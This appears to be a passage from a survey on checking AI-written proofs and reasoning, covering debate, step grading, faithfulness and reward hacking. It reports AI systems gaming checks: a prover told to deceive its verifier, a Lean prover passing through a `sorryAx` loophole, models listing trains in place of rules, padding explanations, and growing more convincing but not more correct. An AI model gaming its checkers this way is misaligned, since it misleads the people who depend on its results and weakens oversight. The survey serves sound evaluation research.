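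The wording of the request also affects the verdict. *SVSR* (2026), a study of reasoning about images and text, compared two ways for a model to check an answer. Solving the problem again was more accurate overall but leaned strongly towards confirming the answer, while looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. When most submitted proofs are wrong, a bias towards confirmation can lead to many wrong proofs being accepted, so it makes sense to ask for a refutation as well as a second solution.

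### Questioning the proof writer

A checker can also question the proof writer. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s under the name *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A good procedure has two properties:

- *Completeness* means that an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim.
- *Soundness* means that a false claim is very unlikely to pass, whatever the prover does.

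Freivalds' check lets a verifier test a claimed matrix product with far less work than multiplying the matrices, and without any back-and-forth with the prover. Suppose a prover claims that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. If C is correct, the two always match. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column, and changing the corresponding entry of r changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr. At most one of any two vectors that differ only in that entry can therefore pass the test. This means a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, and passes ten independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

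This assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop that assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. If a properly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the verifier executes it properly with probability at least c, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). In one example with assumed reliability figures, a person who runs Freivalds' check five times passes a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91% of the time. If the person multiplies the matrices in full instead, these bounds are 6.2% and 94%. More rounds of Freivalds' check would catch more false claims, but would also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

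For questions about a prose proof, q is rarely known. Nobody knows how often asking "why does line 12 follow?" would expose a false theorem, especially if the prover is good at giving plausible answers. When the verifier is a language model, it may accept a bad answer or reject a good one, and its average error rate is a poor guide to how often it will err with a prover that has learned what it accepts. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) therefore claim no formal guarantee for their version of the method in *Trust but Verify*, and instead measure how well it works.

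In their procedure, the prover supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover can reply or change its answer. The prover and verifier keep separate histories, so the verifier never sees the prover's private reasoning. When a single model played both parts in one response, the verdict became less informative, with the gap in accuracy between the accepted answers and the rest shrinking from about 29 percentage points to 14.

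The verifier also has to know the subject. Zhang and colleagues report how often Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted answers that the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (harder questions from many fields), and also tested a stronger pair on the second:

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
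|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not assess. Even the stronger pair's acceptance only doubled the odds that an answer was correct.

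Sedoc and colleagues report that the verifier accepted 77% of answers unchanged for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, while Zhang and colleagues report 55%. Both percentages are rough.

### A prover with instructions to deceive

In those tests the prover defended the answer it judged correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest prover. They gave Sonnet the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and instructed it to defend a wrong one. They did not tell Haiku about this instruction, and they let it question Sonnet for up to 12 rounds.

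Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). In a second condition, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), but the increase could be due to chance.

Surprisingly, both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. This is probably because the deceptive runs covered every question, including easy ones where a wrong answer is hard to defend. Honest mistakes occur mostly on questions where the wrong answer looks right to a capable model, and it may look right to the verifier too. With only 47 honest mistakes, chance could also explain part of the gap.

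The test gives little evidence about how often a deceptive proof would succeed. Each question had four fixed answers and did not ask for a proof. Sonnet followed two simple instructions, but it was not trained against Haiku and could not try many defences and keep the best. Soundness must hold against every possible strategy, so a low success rate for two strategies cannot establish it. Haiku was also so strict that it failed to accept a third of Sonnet's correct answers in the honest runs.

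### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

If the verifier doesn't know enough to ask good questions, a second AI system can ask them. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one system defends a claim, another attacks it, and a person judges. The defender splits the claim into smaller ones, and the opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this with each disputed claim until one is simple enough for the judge to decide. If each round halves the disputed part of a 1,024-line proof, ten rounds reduce it to a single line.

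The method works if the opponent can find the faulty half each time. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported experiments with human debaters in which the opponent often could not. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called such arguments *obfuscated arguments*.

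Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't tell which without factorising the number. Splitting the range further doesn't help, and a judge who checks one small range will almost certainly find no factor there.

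Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factorising is hard and that a missing factor proves nothing. In their physics examples, the honest debater had no such explanation to offer. The judge saw a long argument that one side called sound and the other said must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were correct and a dishonest opponent were attacking it.

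Mathematical proofs are especially vulnerable to this because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong and the judge checks 50 steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 5%.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The procedure goes like this:

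1. The prover splits its claim into a small number of subclaims.
2. The opponent, now called the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges the remaining claim directly.

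The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks will usually be true, and the estimate will then be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

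Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match any dishonest prover on average, using not much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number that measures stability.

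Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If two-thirds of the studies support the drug, a few bad ones don't change the majority, and ρ is 4. A proof that needs every one of its 1,000 steps is much less stable. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion fails can be as high as 100%, so ρ is 1,000. An estimator could defeat a correct proof of this kind by casting a little doubt on every step.

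Prover-estimator debate is therefore poorly suited to long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The main theorem in an earlier version of their own paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of them later found and corrected the mistake. The acknowledgements thank Lean for not accepting another author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

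## Checking reasoning that ends in an answer, not a theorem

Many problems ask for a number or a formula instead of a proof. Anyone who knows the right answer can check the result in seconds, but a right answer can come from wrong reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram ball that has fallen 5 metres from rest, with gravity at 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance. A correct solution first uses v² = 2gh to find that v² = 100. It then uses ½mv² to find that the energy is 100 joules.

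A second solution uses two wrong formulas, v² = gh for the speed and mv² for the energy. They give v² = 50 and an energy of 2 × 50 = 100 joules, which is correct because the first error halves the energy and the second doubles it. The errors cancel for every mass and height, so trying other numbers won't expose them. Asking for the speed would expose them, since the second solution gives about 7 metres per second instead of 10.

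### Outcome checks and step checks

An *outcome check* covers only the final answer, while a *step check* covers each step that leads to it. An outcome check is enough when only the answer matters and there is a reliable way to test it. For example, a factorisation of a large number can be checked by multiplying the factors. The steps need checking when nobody knows the answer, when a guess could easily be right, or when someone plans to reuse the method.

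According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, some researchers train graders to predict whether a step is correct, and others train them to predict how likely it is to lead to a right answer. Restating the problem is correct but may bring the solution no closer. The formula v² = gh is wrong but leads to the right energy if a later error cancels it, so a grader of the second kind could give it a high score.

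### How often right answers come from wrong reasoning

Measurements vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students judged whether every step of a competition solution followed from the earlier ones. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 32 problems that a smaller model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and checking that it fits. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), physicists and language models separately looked for the first false statement in each solution to a set of hard physics questions.

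| Study | Models | What counted as a failure | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Any step that does not follow | 50% (59 of 117) |
| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Unsound reasoning | 14% (4 of 29) |
| Mang and colleagues | o4-mini | Unsound reasoning | 48% (12 of 25) |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models | A shortcut in place of a derivation | 8% to 44%, depending on the model |
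| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any false statement | 16% (24 of 154) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same three | A failure in the argument for the answer | 1% (2 of 154) |

In the first row, a right answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. The two models wrote solutions to 146 problems, and 88 of those solutions had unsound reasoning. Of those 88, 59 (67%) still reached the right answer, so a right answer raised the odds that the reasoning was sound by a factor of only about 1.5. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

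Some of these successes are coincidences. Mang and colleagues give the example of cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others probably come from memory. Mang and colleagues use the term *miracle step* for when the right answer appears after a derivation that does not lead to it. When they made the smaller model answer without any reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws.

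The figures for shortcuts should be read with more care, because a shortcut can be valid. In one example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the expected number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right.

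They also treat their figures as lower bounds, because the three language models used as judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. But about a third of the solutions in that comparison contained shortcuts. If only 10% did, the same error rates would produce about four false alarms for every miss, so the lowest figures could be too high.

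The last two rows of the table differ because most false statements were harmless. In 22 of the 24 cases, the model repaired the error, made it in a side remark, or made a slip too small to affect the answer. In one of the other two, the question was whether a mute lowers a violin's resonance frequency. The model argued that the *amplitude* falls and answered "down", which was right because the frequency also falls. In the other, it wrongly claimed that two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, were equal, but the question was only how many values were below 14.

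*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,260 pieces of displayed reasoning and found that the models trained to reason at length did not use most of their wrong steps to derive the final answer. Counting every false statement in long reasoning therefore overstates how often the argument fails.

### Grading each step

Language models can grade the steps, and combining several graders can help. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), each grader lists the errors it finds, and the system merges the lists or has the graders debate them. On Hard2Verify, the benchmark with steps labelled by mathematicians, three copies of GPT-OSS-120B did better than Claude Opus 4.6 at less than a sixth of the cost. Pandit and colleagues had gained almost nothing from majority votes. Unlike a majority vote, a merged list can keep an error that only one grader noticed.

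A solution can be inadequate even if every step is correct, so *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) also evaluates whether the reasoning addresses the question and whether it establishes the answer. Suppose someone tries to find the largest value of x(6 − x) by calculating that x = 2 gives 8, x = 3 gives 9 and x = 4 gives 8, and answers 9. The calculations and the answer are right, but the solution doesn't show that no other x gives a larger value.

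Giving graders the right answer mostly helps them check the final answer. When Yeadon and colleagues did this with eight graders, the share of wrong-answer solutions that the graders flagged rose by 30 percentage points, but the graders did no better on solutions that contained an error but reached the right answer.

Seven of the graders then received 82 wrong solutions, with each solution's own wrong answer presented as known to be correct. They flagged far fewer of these solutions than when they had no answer. Claude Fable 5, the best grader without an answer, flagged 83% without one and 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a grader had located the first error exactly when it had no answer. Given the false answer, the same grader passed the solution in 98 of those cases (55%).

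This can happen by accident, because answer keys contain mistakes. Researchers closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a faulty reference answer. It is safer to have the grader judge the steps without seeing the reference answer, and to compare the final answer separately.

### Translating steps into logic

Another method is to translate each step into formal logic and have a program check whether it follows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is that Charlie is at most 18. This does not follow from the birth year alone, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. A logic solver can then confirm the step. A supplied document provides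 the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify.

If the step had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the solver could not have derived it. Feng and colleagues call this a contradiction, but the step is only unsupported, since a 14-year-old satisfies both limits. A contradiction means that the step, a premise or a translation is wrong, whereas an unsupported step may just need a premise that the system hasn't found.

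VeriCoT could verify all the reasoning for only a minority of the answers in each of its three tests:

| Questions | Answers with fully verified reasoning | Verified answers that were right | All answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45% | 94% | 76% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 81% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 80% |

On the biomedical questions, passing the check hardly changed the chance that an answer was right. Failing such a check can also be weak evidence that an answer is wrong. In *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of one set of logic puzzles correctly, although 64% of its steps did not pass. Some of these steps may have failed because of a bad translation earlier in the reasoning. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) explains that a step cannot pass by relying on a failed step, even if the original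 reasoning was correct.

LogicTrack checks steps while the model is still writing and makes the model go back when a step scores too low. On another set of puzzles, this cut the share of Gemini's steps that failed the check from 76% to 28%. The reasoning became easier to verify, but the share of right answers did not improve, going from 79% to 78%.

For mathematics, *Safe* (2025) translates individual steps into Lean. If a solution goes from 2x + 6 > 10 to x > 2, the first inequality becomes the hypothesis and the second becomes the theorem to prove. The translating model can mark a step as beyond what Lean can handle or not worth checking, and an error in such a step goes undetected.

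Unstated assumptions are a problem for all these systems, because a solver accepts whatever premises it receives. VeriCoT can have a language model judge whether each premise is reasonable, but that part of the check is only as reliable as the model. *Theoria* (2026) requires a solution to state and justify every premise before using it, which at least makes the assumptions visible. A misreading is harder to catch, because if both the solution and the translation treat "under 21" as including people aged 21, the solver will confirm every step that follows from the mistake.

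### Working backward from the answer

A checker can also test the answer against the original conditions. This skips the intermediate reasoning, so a long and confusing derivation can't mislead the checker. But a lucky guess would pass, and so can an incomplete answer. Suppose the task is to find every real number x for which x² = 5x, and an AI system divides both sides by x and answers 5. Substituting 5 gives 25 = 25, so the answer passes, although the division has lost the solution x = 0.

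*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines this with a forward check, in four stages:

1. The system tests the answer against the conditions in the problem, using software for exact calculations.
2. It lists the solution's main claims in order and checks that each follows from the conditions and the earlier claims, and that the answer is complete.
3. If either check fails, it revises the solution, or the check itself if that was at fault.
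4. After revising a solution, it discards any earlier pass, and it accepts a solution only when the same version passes both checks.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 170 competition problems with seven model configurations. At first, 45.6% of the answers were right. The backward check alone raised this to 54.4%, the forward check alone to 61.4% and both together to 65.7%. The full system corrected 40.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.1% of the right ones wrong. The strongest configuration, which started at 88.8%, did not improve. These figures measure only whether the answers were right, so they don't show how often the accepted reasoning was valid.

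Checking a solution against the problem's original conditions can reveal that it left one out. This doesn't help if the checking model misreads the problem in the same way as the model that wrote the solution.

### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the answer

All these methods examine the reasoning a model displays, often called its *chain of thought*. The model may have reached the answer another way, for example by recalling it, and then written a valid derivation. Displayed reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) breaks this into three conditions: the reasoning determines the answer, it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it changes the answer.

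Faithfulness matters little for a theorem, because a valid proof establishes its theorem however the writer found it. Mathematicians often publish arguments that look nothing like how they first found the result. Faithfulness matters much more when readers use the reasoning as evidence about the model. Suppose a model copies an answer from a leaked answer key and displays a correct derivation. The derivation still supports the answer, but it would mislead someone reading it to detect cheating or to judge whether the model could solve similar problems.

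Many experiments test faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites cases in which a model argues for "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and also when asked whether Y is greater than X.

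Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the steps a model displays affect what it writes next. They took solutions with right answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, a small model, 3.9% of the continuations on school arithmetic problems ended in a wrong answer, compared with 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The two sets had different kinds of alterations, but when Jia and Mu changed numbers in solutions to harder arithmetic problems, as they had for the school problems, the figure was 64.5%.

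Jia and Mu conclude that the model largely ignores its written reasoning on easy tasks and depends on it on hard ones. The claim about hard tasks is better supported. On easy tasks, a model that finds a wrong step may redo it, which doesn't show that the original step played no part in the answer. Still, the result fits two findings that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports from other work: reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

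The links between steps can be misleading too. Lee and colleagues measured how strongly each step influenced later ones and found that the results did not match the connections shown in the text. A line that begins with "therefore" may depend little on the line before it. A researcher can test whether a stated reason affected an answer by changing that reason in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes.

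## What happens when the proof writer is trained to pass the check

Most of the error rates so far come from work that nobody had selected or trained to pass the checker. But AI developers also use checkers to build proof writers. They keep the attempts a checker accepts, let the system revise its proofs in response to objections, or train it with the checker's verdict as the reward. Each method puts more pressure on the checker than the one before. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a checker's approval without doing what the check should measure.

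### Choosing among many attempts

Suppose a checker passes 5% of wrong proofs, and a theorem is too hard for the proof writer, so all its attempts are wrong. One attempt has a 5% chance of passing. If the proof writer makes 64 independent attempts and submits any that pass, the chance that it submits at least one wrong proof is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

The chance that at least one wrong proof passes depends on both numbers:

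| Wrong proofs passed | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 27% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance that at least one wrong proof passes below 1% over 64 attempts, the checker could pass no more than about one wrong proof in 6,400. No language-model grader described so far comes close to that rate.

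Attempts by one system usually aren't independent. If they all repeat an error that the checker catches, extra attempts don't make a wrong proof more likely to pass. If the system's most likely error is one the checker misses, a wrong proof may pass on the first attempt.

### Searching with the checker's feedback

Independent attempts pass the check by luck, but a system that receives the checker's objections can revise its proof towards acceptance. In a common setup for olympiad problems, one copy of a model writes a proof, a second copy lists its flaws, and the first revises it until the second accepts. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this process can settle on a wrong proof that both copies consider basically correct. Each revision removes something the second copy objected to, so the remaining errors are ones it can't detect.

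*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 30 hard olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, one system produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row. Another grader, which had a human reference solution, judged most of those solutions completely wrong.

When Dang and colleagues ran the same system once themselves, they found only one wrong acceptance, although their grading method would have missed some. In the accepted text, the proof writer stated that it had not found a complete solution and claimed only two partial results. Dang and colleagues trace such acceptances to a logical loophole in the grader's instructions. For instance, a grader that only checks whether each claim is justified could pass an honest but incomplete answer.

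In a search, a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection, because a false acceptance ends the search, while a false rejection only leads to another round. Dang and colleagues compared two versions of their grader on 1,000 solutions with human grades. One version matched the human grade category more often (50% against 28%) but also passed more of the solutions that humans had found inadequate (27% against 17%). That version seems to have produced worse results when it guided the search.

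### Training on the verdict

Selection and search leave the proof writer unchanged, but reinforcement learning makes the kind of error that the check accepts more common in everything the writer produces afterwards.

Suppose that on hard problems 1% of a system's drafts are correct, and another 2% skip the hard step with the words "by a standard argument". The grader accepts both kinds and rejects the rest. Training then rewards the phrase twice as often as a correct proof. The phrase also works on every problem, whereas the idea behind a correct proof may help with only a few. If nearly every draft eventually contains the phrase, the grader will accept nearly 100% of wrong drafts, up from about 2%.

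Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in an idealised form of training that proceeds in tiny steps. They assume that the checker accepts every correct output, and sort outputs into correct ones, accepted errors and rejected ones. Let *g*, *h* and *n* be the directions in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of each group's probability fastest (*g* for correct outputs, *h* for accepted errors, *n* for rejected ones). If *q* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then *q* grows exactly when

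(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0.

The dot means a product that is positive when two directions roughly agree. The first term is therefore positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also tend to favour accepted errors over correct outputs. Learning to write in a confident, finished style might have this effect. The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can help make further accepted errors more common. But the share of errors shrinks if the first term is negative enough to outweigh the second.

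In a simple simulation, how accuracy changed during training depended on the share of accepted outputs that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, the system became more accurate as its reward rose. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

The reward rises in all three cases, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell them apart. Moya and colleagues prove that even the complete training record is not enough to detect accepted errors, because the checker would have given the same verdicts if every accepted output had been correct. Detecting these errors requires examining accepted outputs by other means.

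### Lean proofs that rested on a placeholder

The best-documented case in formal mathematics is DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model that DeepSeek trained by rewarding it when Lean accepted its proofs. DeepSeek reported that the model exploited a fault in the software around Lean's kernel that let a certain command leave a step unfinished without Lean reporting it. The code compiled and passed a text scan for `sorry`, but the theorem still depended on the placeholder axiom `sorryAx`.

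Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much this inflated the model's results on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems. They gave it 32 or 128 attempts per problem. In plain sampling, the attempts were independent. In *tree search*, the system proposed intermediate goals and spent more attempts on those that had scored well. Bodla and Yang then listed the axioms behind every proof that had compiled and passed the scan:

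| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Removed by the axiom audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, making four times as many attempts seemed to solve five more problems but actually solved only one more. At 128 attempts, more than 40% of the apparent solutions were false with either method.

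Tree search produced more false proofs than plain sampling, but also more genuine ones. Bodla and Yang suggest that search could produce more successes from a trick the model already uses, but they do not attribute the difference to the search method. Each count comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The same audit found no such false proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover.

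Bodla and Yang tested a finished model, so their counts don't show how the model acquired the habit, which may have begun by accident. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), the developer of SafeVerify, examined one of the model's proofs with this gap. The unfinished step was a failed attempt to prove a true statement, the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. In the same discussion, Jason Rute suggested that the model might have treated the command as a legitimate step.

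*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes another Lean prover. When its developers evaluated it, they checked that each proof compiled. They also checked that it still addressed the original theorem, to stop the model from altering the statement or producing "hacked" proofs.

### Checkers that miss part of the task

Controlled experiments can show the effects of a weak check more directly, because the researchers know the right answers and can hide them from training.

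Moya and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The checker compared only the last two digits. If the right output was 58316, for example, it would also accept 00016. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

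The experiment made hacking unusually easy. Besides supplying the hint, the researchers had first trained the model on a mixture with equal numbers of correct answers and errors that the check accepted. The experiment shows that training can replace correct work with accepted errors almost completely, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens when researchers haven't deliberately created the conditions for it.

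*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which the task is to find a general rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels the ones that go east. A good answer would be "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker only tests whether an answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a list with no rule, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", also passes.

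To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested each answer again. Renaming breaks an answer that lists trains by name but not one that states a real rule. Models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, gave 498 answers that passed the original test but failed the renamed one. Of these, 458 were on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini gave no such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers looked like rules but were still lists, because they named one particular car from each eastbound train.

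GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral gave no such answers, but they differ from the other models in much more than their training. Stronger evidence comes from two copies of one model that Helff and colleagues trained identically except for the checker. In the copy trained with the original checker, a gap between the two test scores opened midway through training and kept widening, while in the copy trained with the renaming test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

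### Training with an exact score in the background

Not every weakness in a checker leads to hacking. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compared several kinds of weakness. The model had to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action. The policy used ten facts, such as the user's role, and the model had to name the ones that settled the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of these facts, so a program can calculate the correct answer exactly.

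They trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps with different checkers, while the exact program scored every answer in the background. The model started with an exact score of 0.731 out of 1. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs:

| Checker used for training | Final exact score |
|---|---|
| The exact program | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Tests only whether the named facts are enough to force the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
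| Tests only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each fact with a 15% chance | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Has a language model identify the named facts | 0.865 |

The checker that tested only whether the facts given were sufficient could not penalise irrelevant ones, and the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation named eight facts when three had settled the decision. In the first run, this checker's score ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. A proof grader that gives points for every necessary step but never deducts any for false or irrelevant steps would have a similar weakness.

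When the checker looked only at the decision, the model was learning nothing more than it was hacking. Nearly every answer earned full marks almost from the start, and in 137 of the 150 steps the reward did not favor any answer over another.

The checker with a missing rule did little or no harm. It often gave the wrong score but usually still ranked the better of two explanations higher. This kind of training compares answers within a group, so their order matters more than their scores.

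Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the test of the padding-prone checker in ten further runs with other software and models. Its final exact score was lower than the exact program's in every run, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for why the gap was smaller, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

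### Errors that become more convincing

The checkers in these experiments had obvious blind spots. A language-model grader's weaknesses are harder to describe, but a model can still learn to exploit them through training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer school arithmetic problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and then learn to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Zhou measured how many answers were right with a hidden answer key that was not used in training.

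After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about three percentage points, with no comparable inflation in the judge's acceptance rate.

The wrong answers had become harder to detect. Zhou gave them to a copy of the judge from before training, so any change in the acceptance rate had to come from the answers. On a sample of 128 problems, this copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. On the full test set, a pass from the judge multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 1.5 before training. After training, it multiplied them by less than 1.1, so a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

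Judges that played no part in the training also became easier to fool. A judge from the Llama family accepted 57% of the wrong answers after training, up from 48%, and one from the Gemma family accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel drawn from three model families, whose vote had to be unanimous, accepted 55%, up from 44%. Using a separate judge therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

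The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, the model started at about 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only about nine percentage points. The gap can be largest on problems that a system rarely solves, as is usual with open problems in mathematics. However, Zhou tested final answers rather than proofs, and a proof gives a grader more to examine.

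### Prose proofs

In the most useful experiment for prose proofs, researchers would save versions of a proof writer at intervals during training. Experts would then grade the proofs that the training grader accepts, without knowing which version wrote them. If the share of wrong proofs rose in later versions, the proof writer would be learning to exploit the grader. No published experiment of this kind seems to settle the question.

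The nearest attempt is *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to write olympiad proofs in prose. The model first learned to imitate proofs by a larger model. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-20B scoring its proofs against a detailed marking scheme for each problem. The two stages together raised the system's score on one benchmark from 20% to 40%, according to a different grader, Gemini 3 Pro, but almost all of that gain came from the imitation stage. On a second benchmark, reinforcement learning raised the score from 33% to 45%.

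An experienced member of the team then read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. This evaluator agreed with Gemini on most problems, although Gemini sometimes graded slightly more generously. They differed widely on one problem, where the proof relied on heavy computation and the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps.

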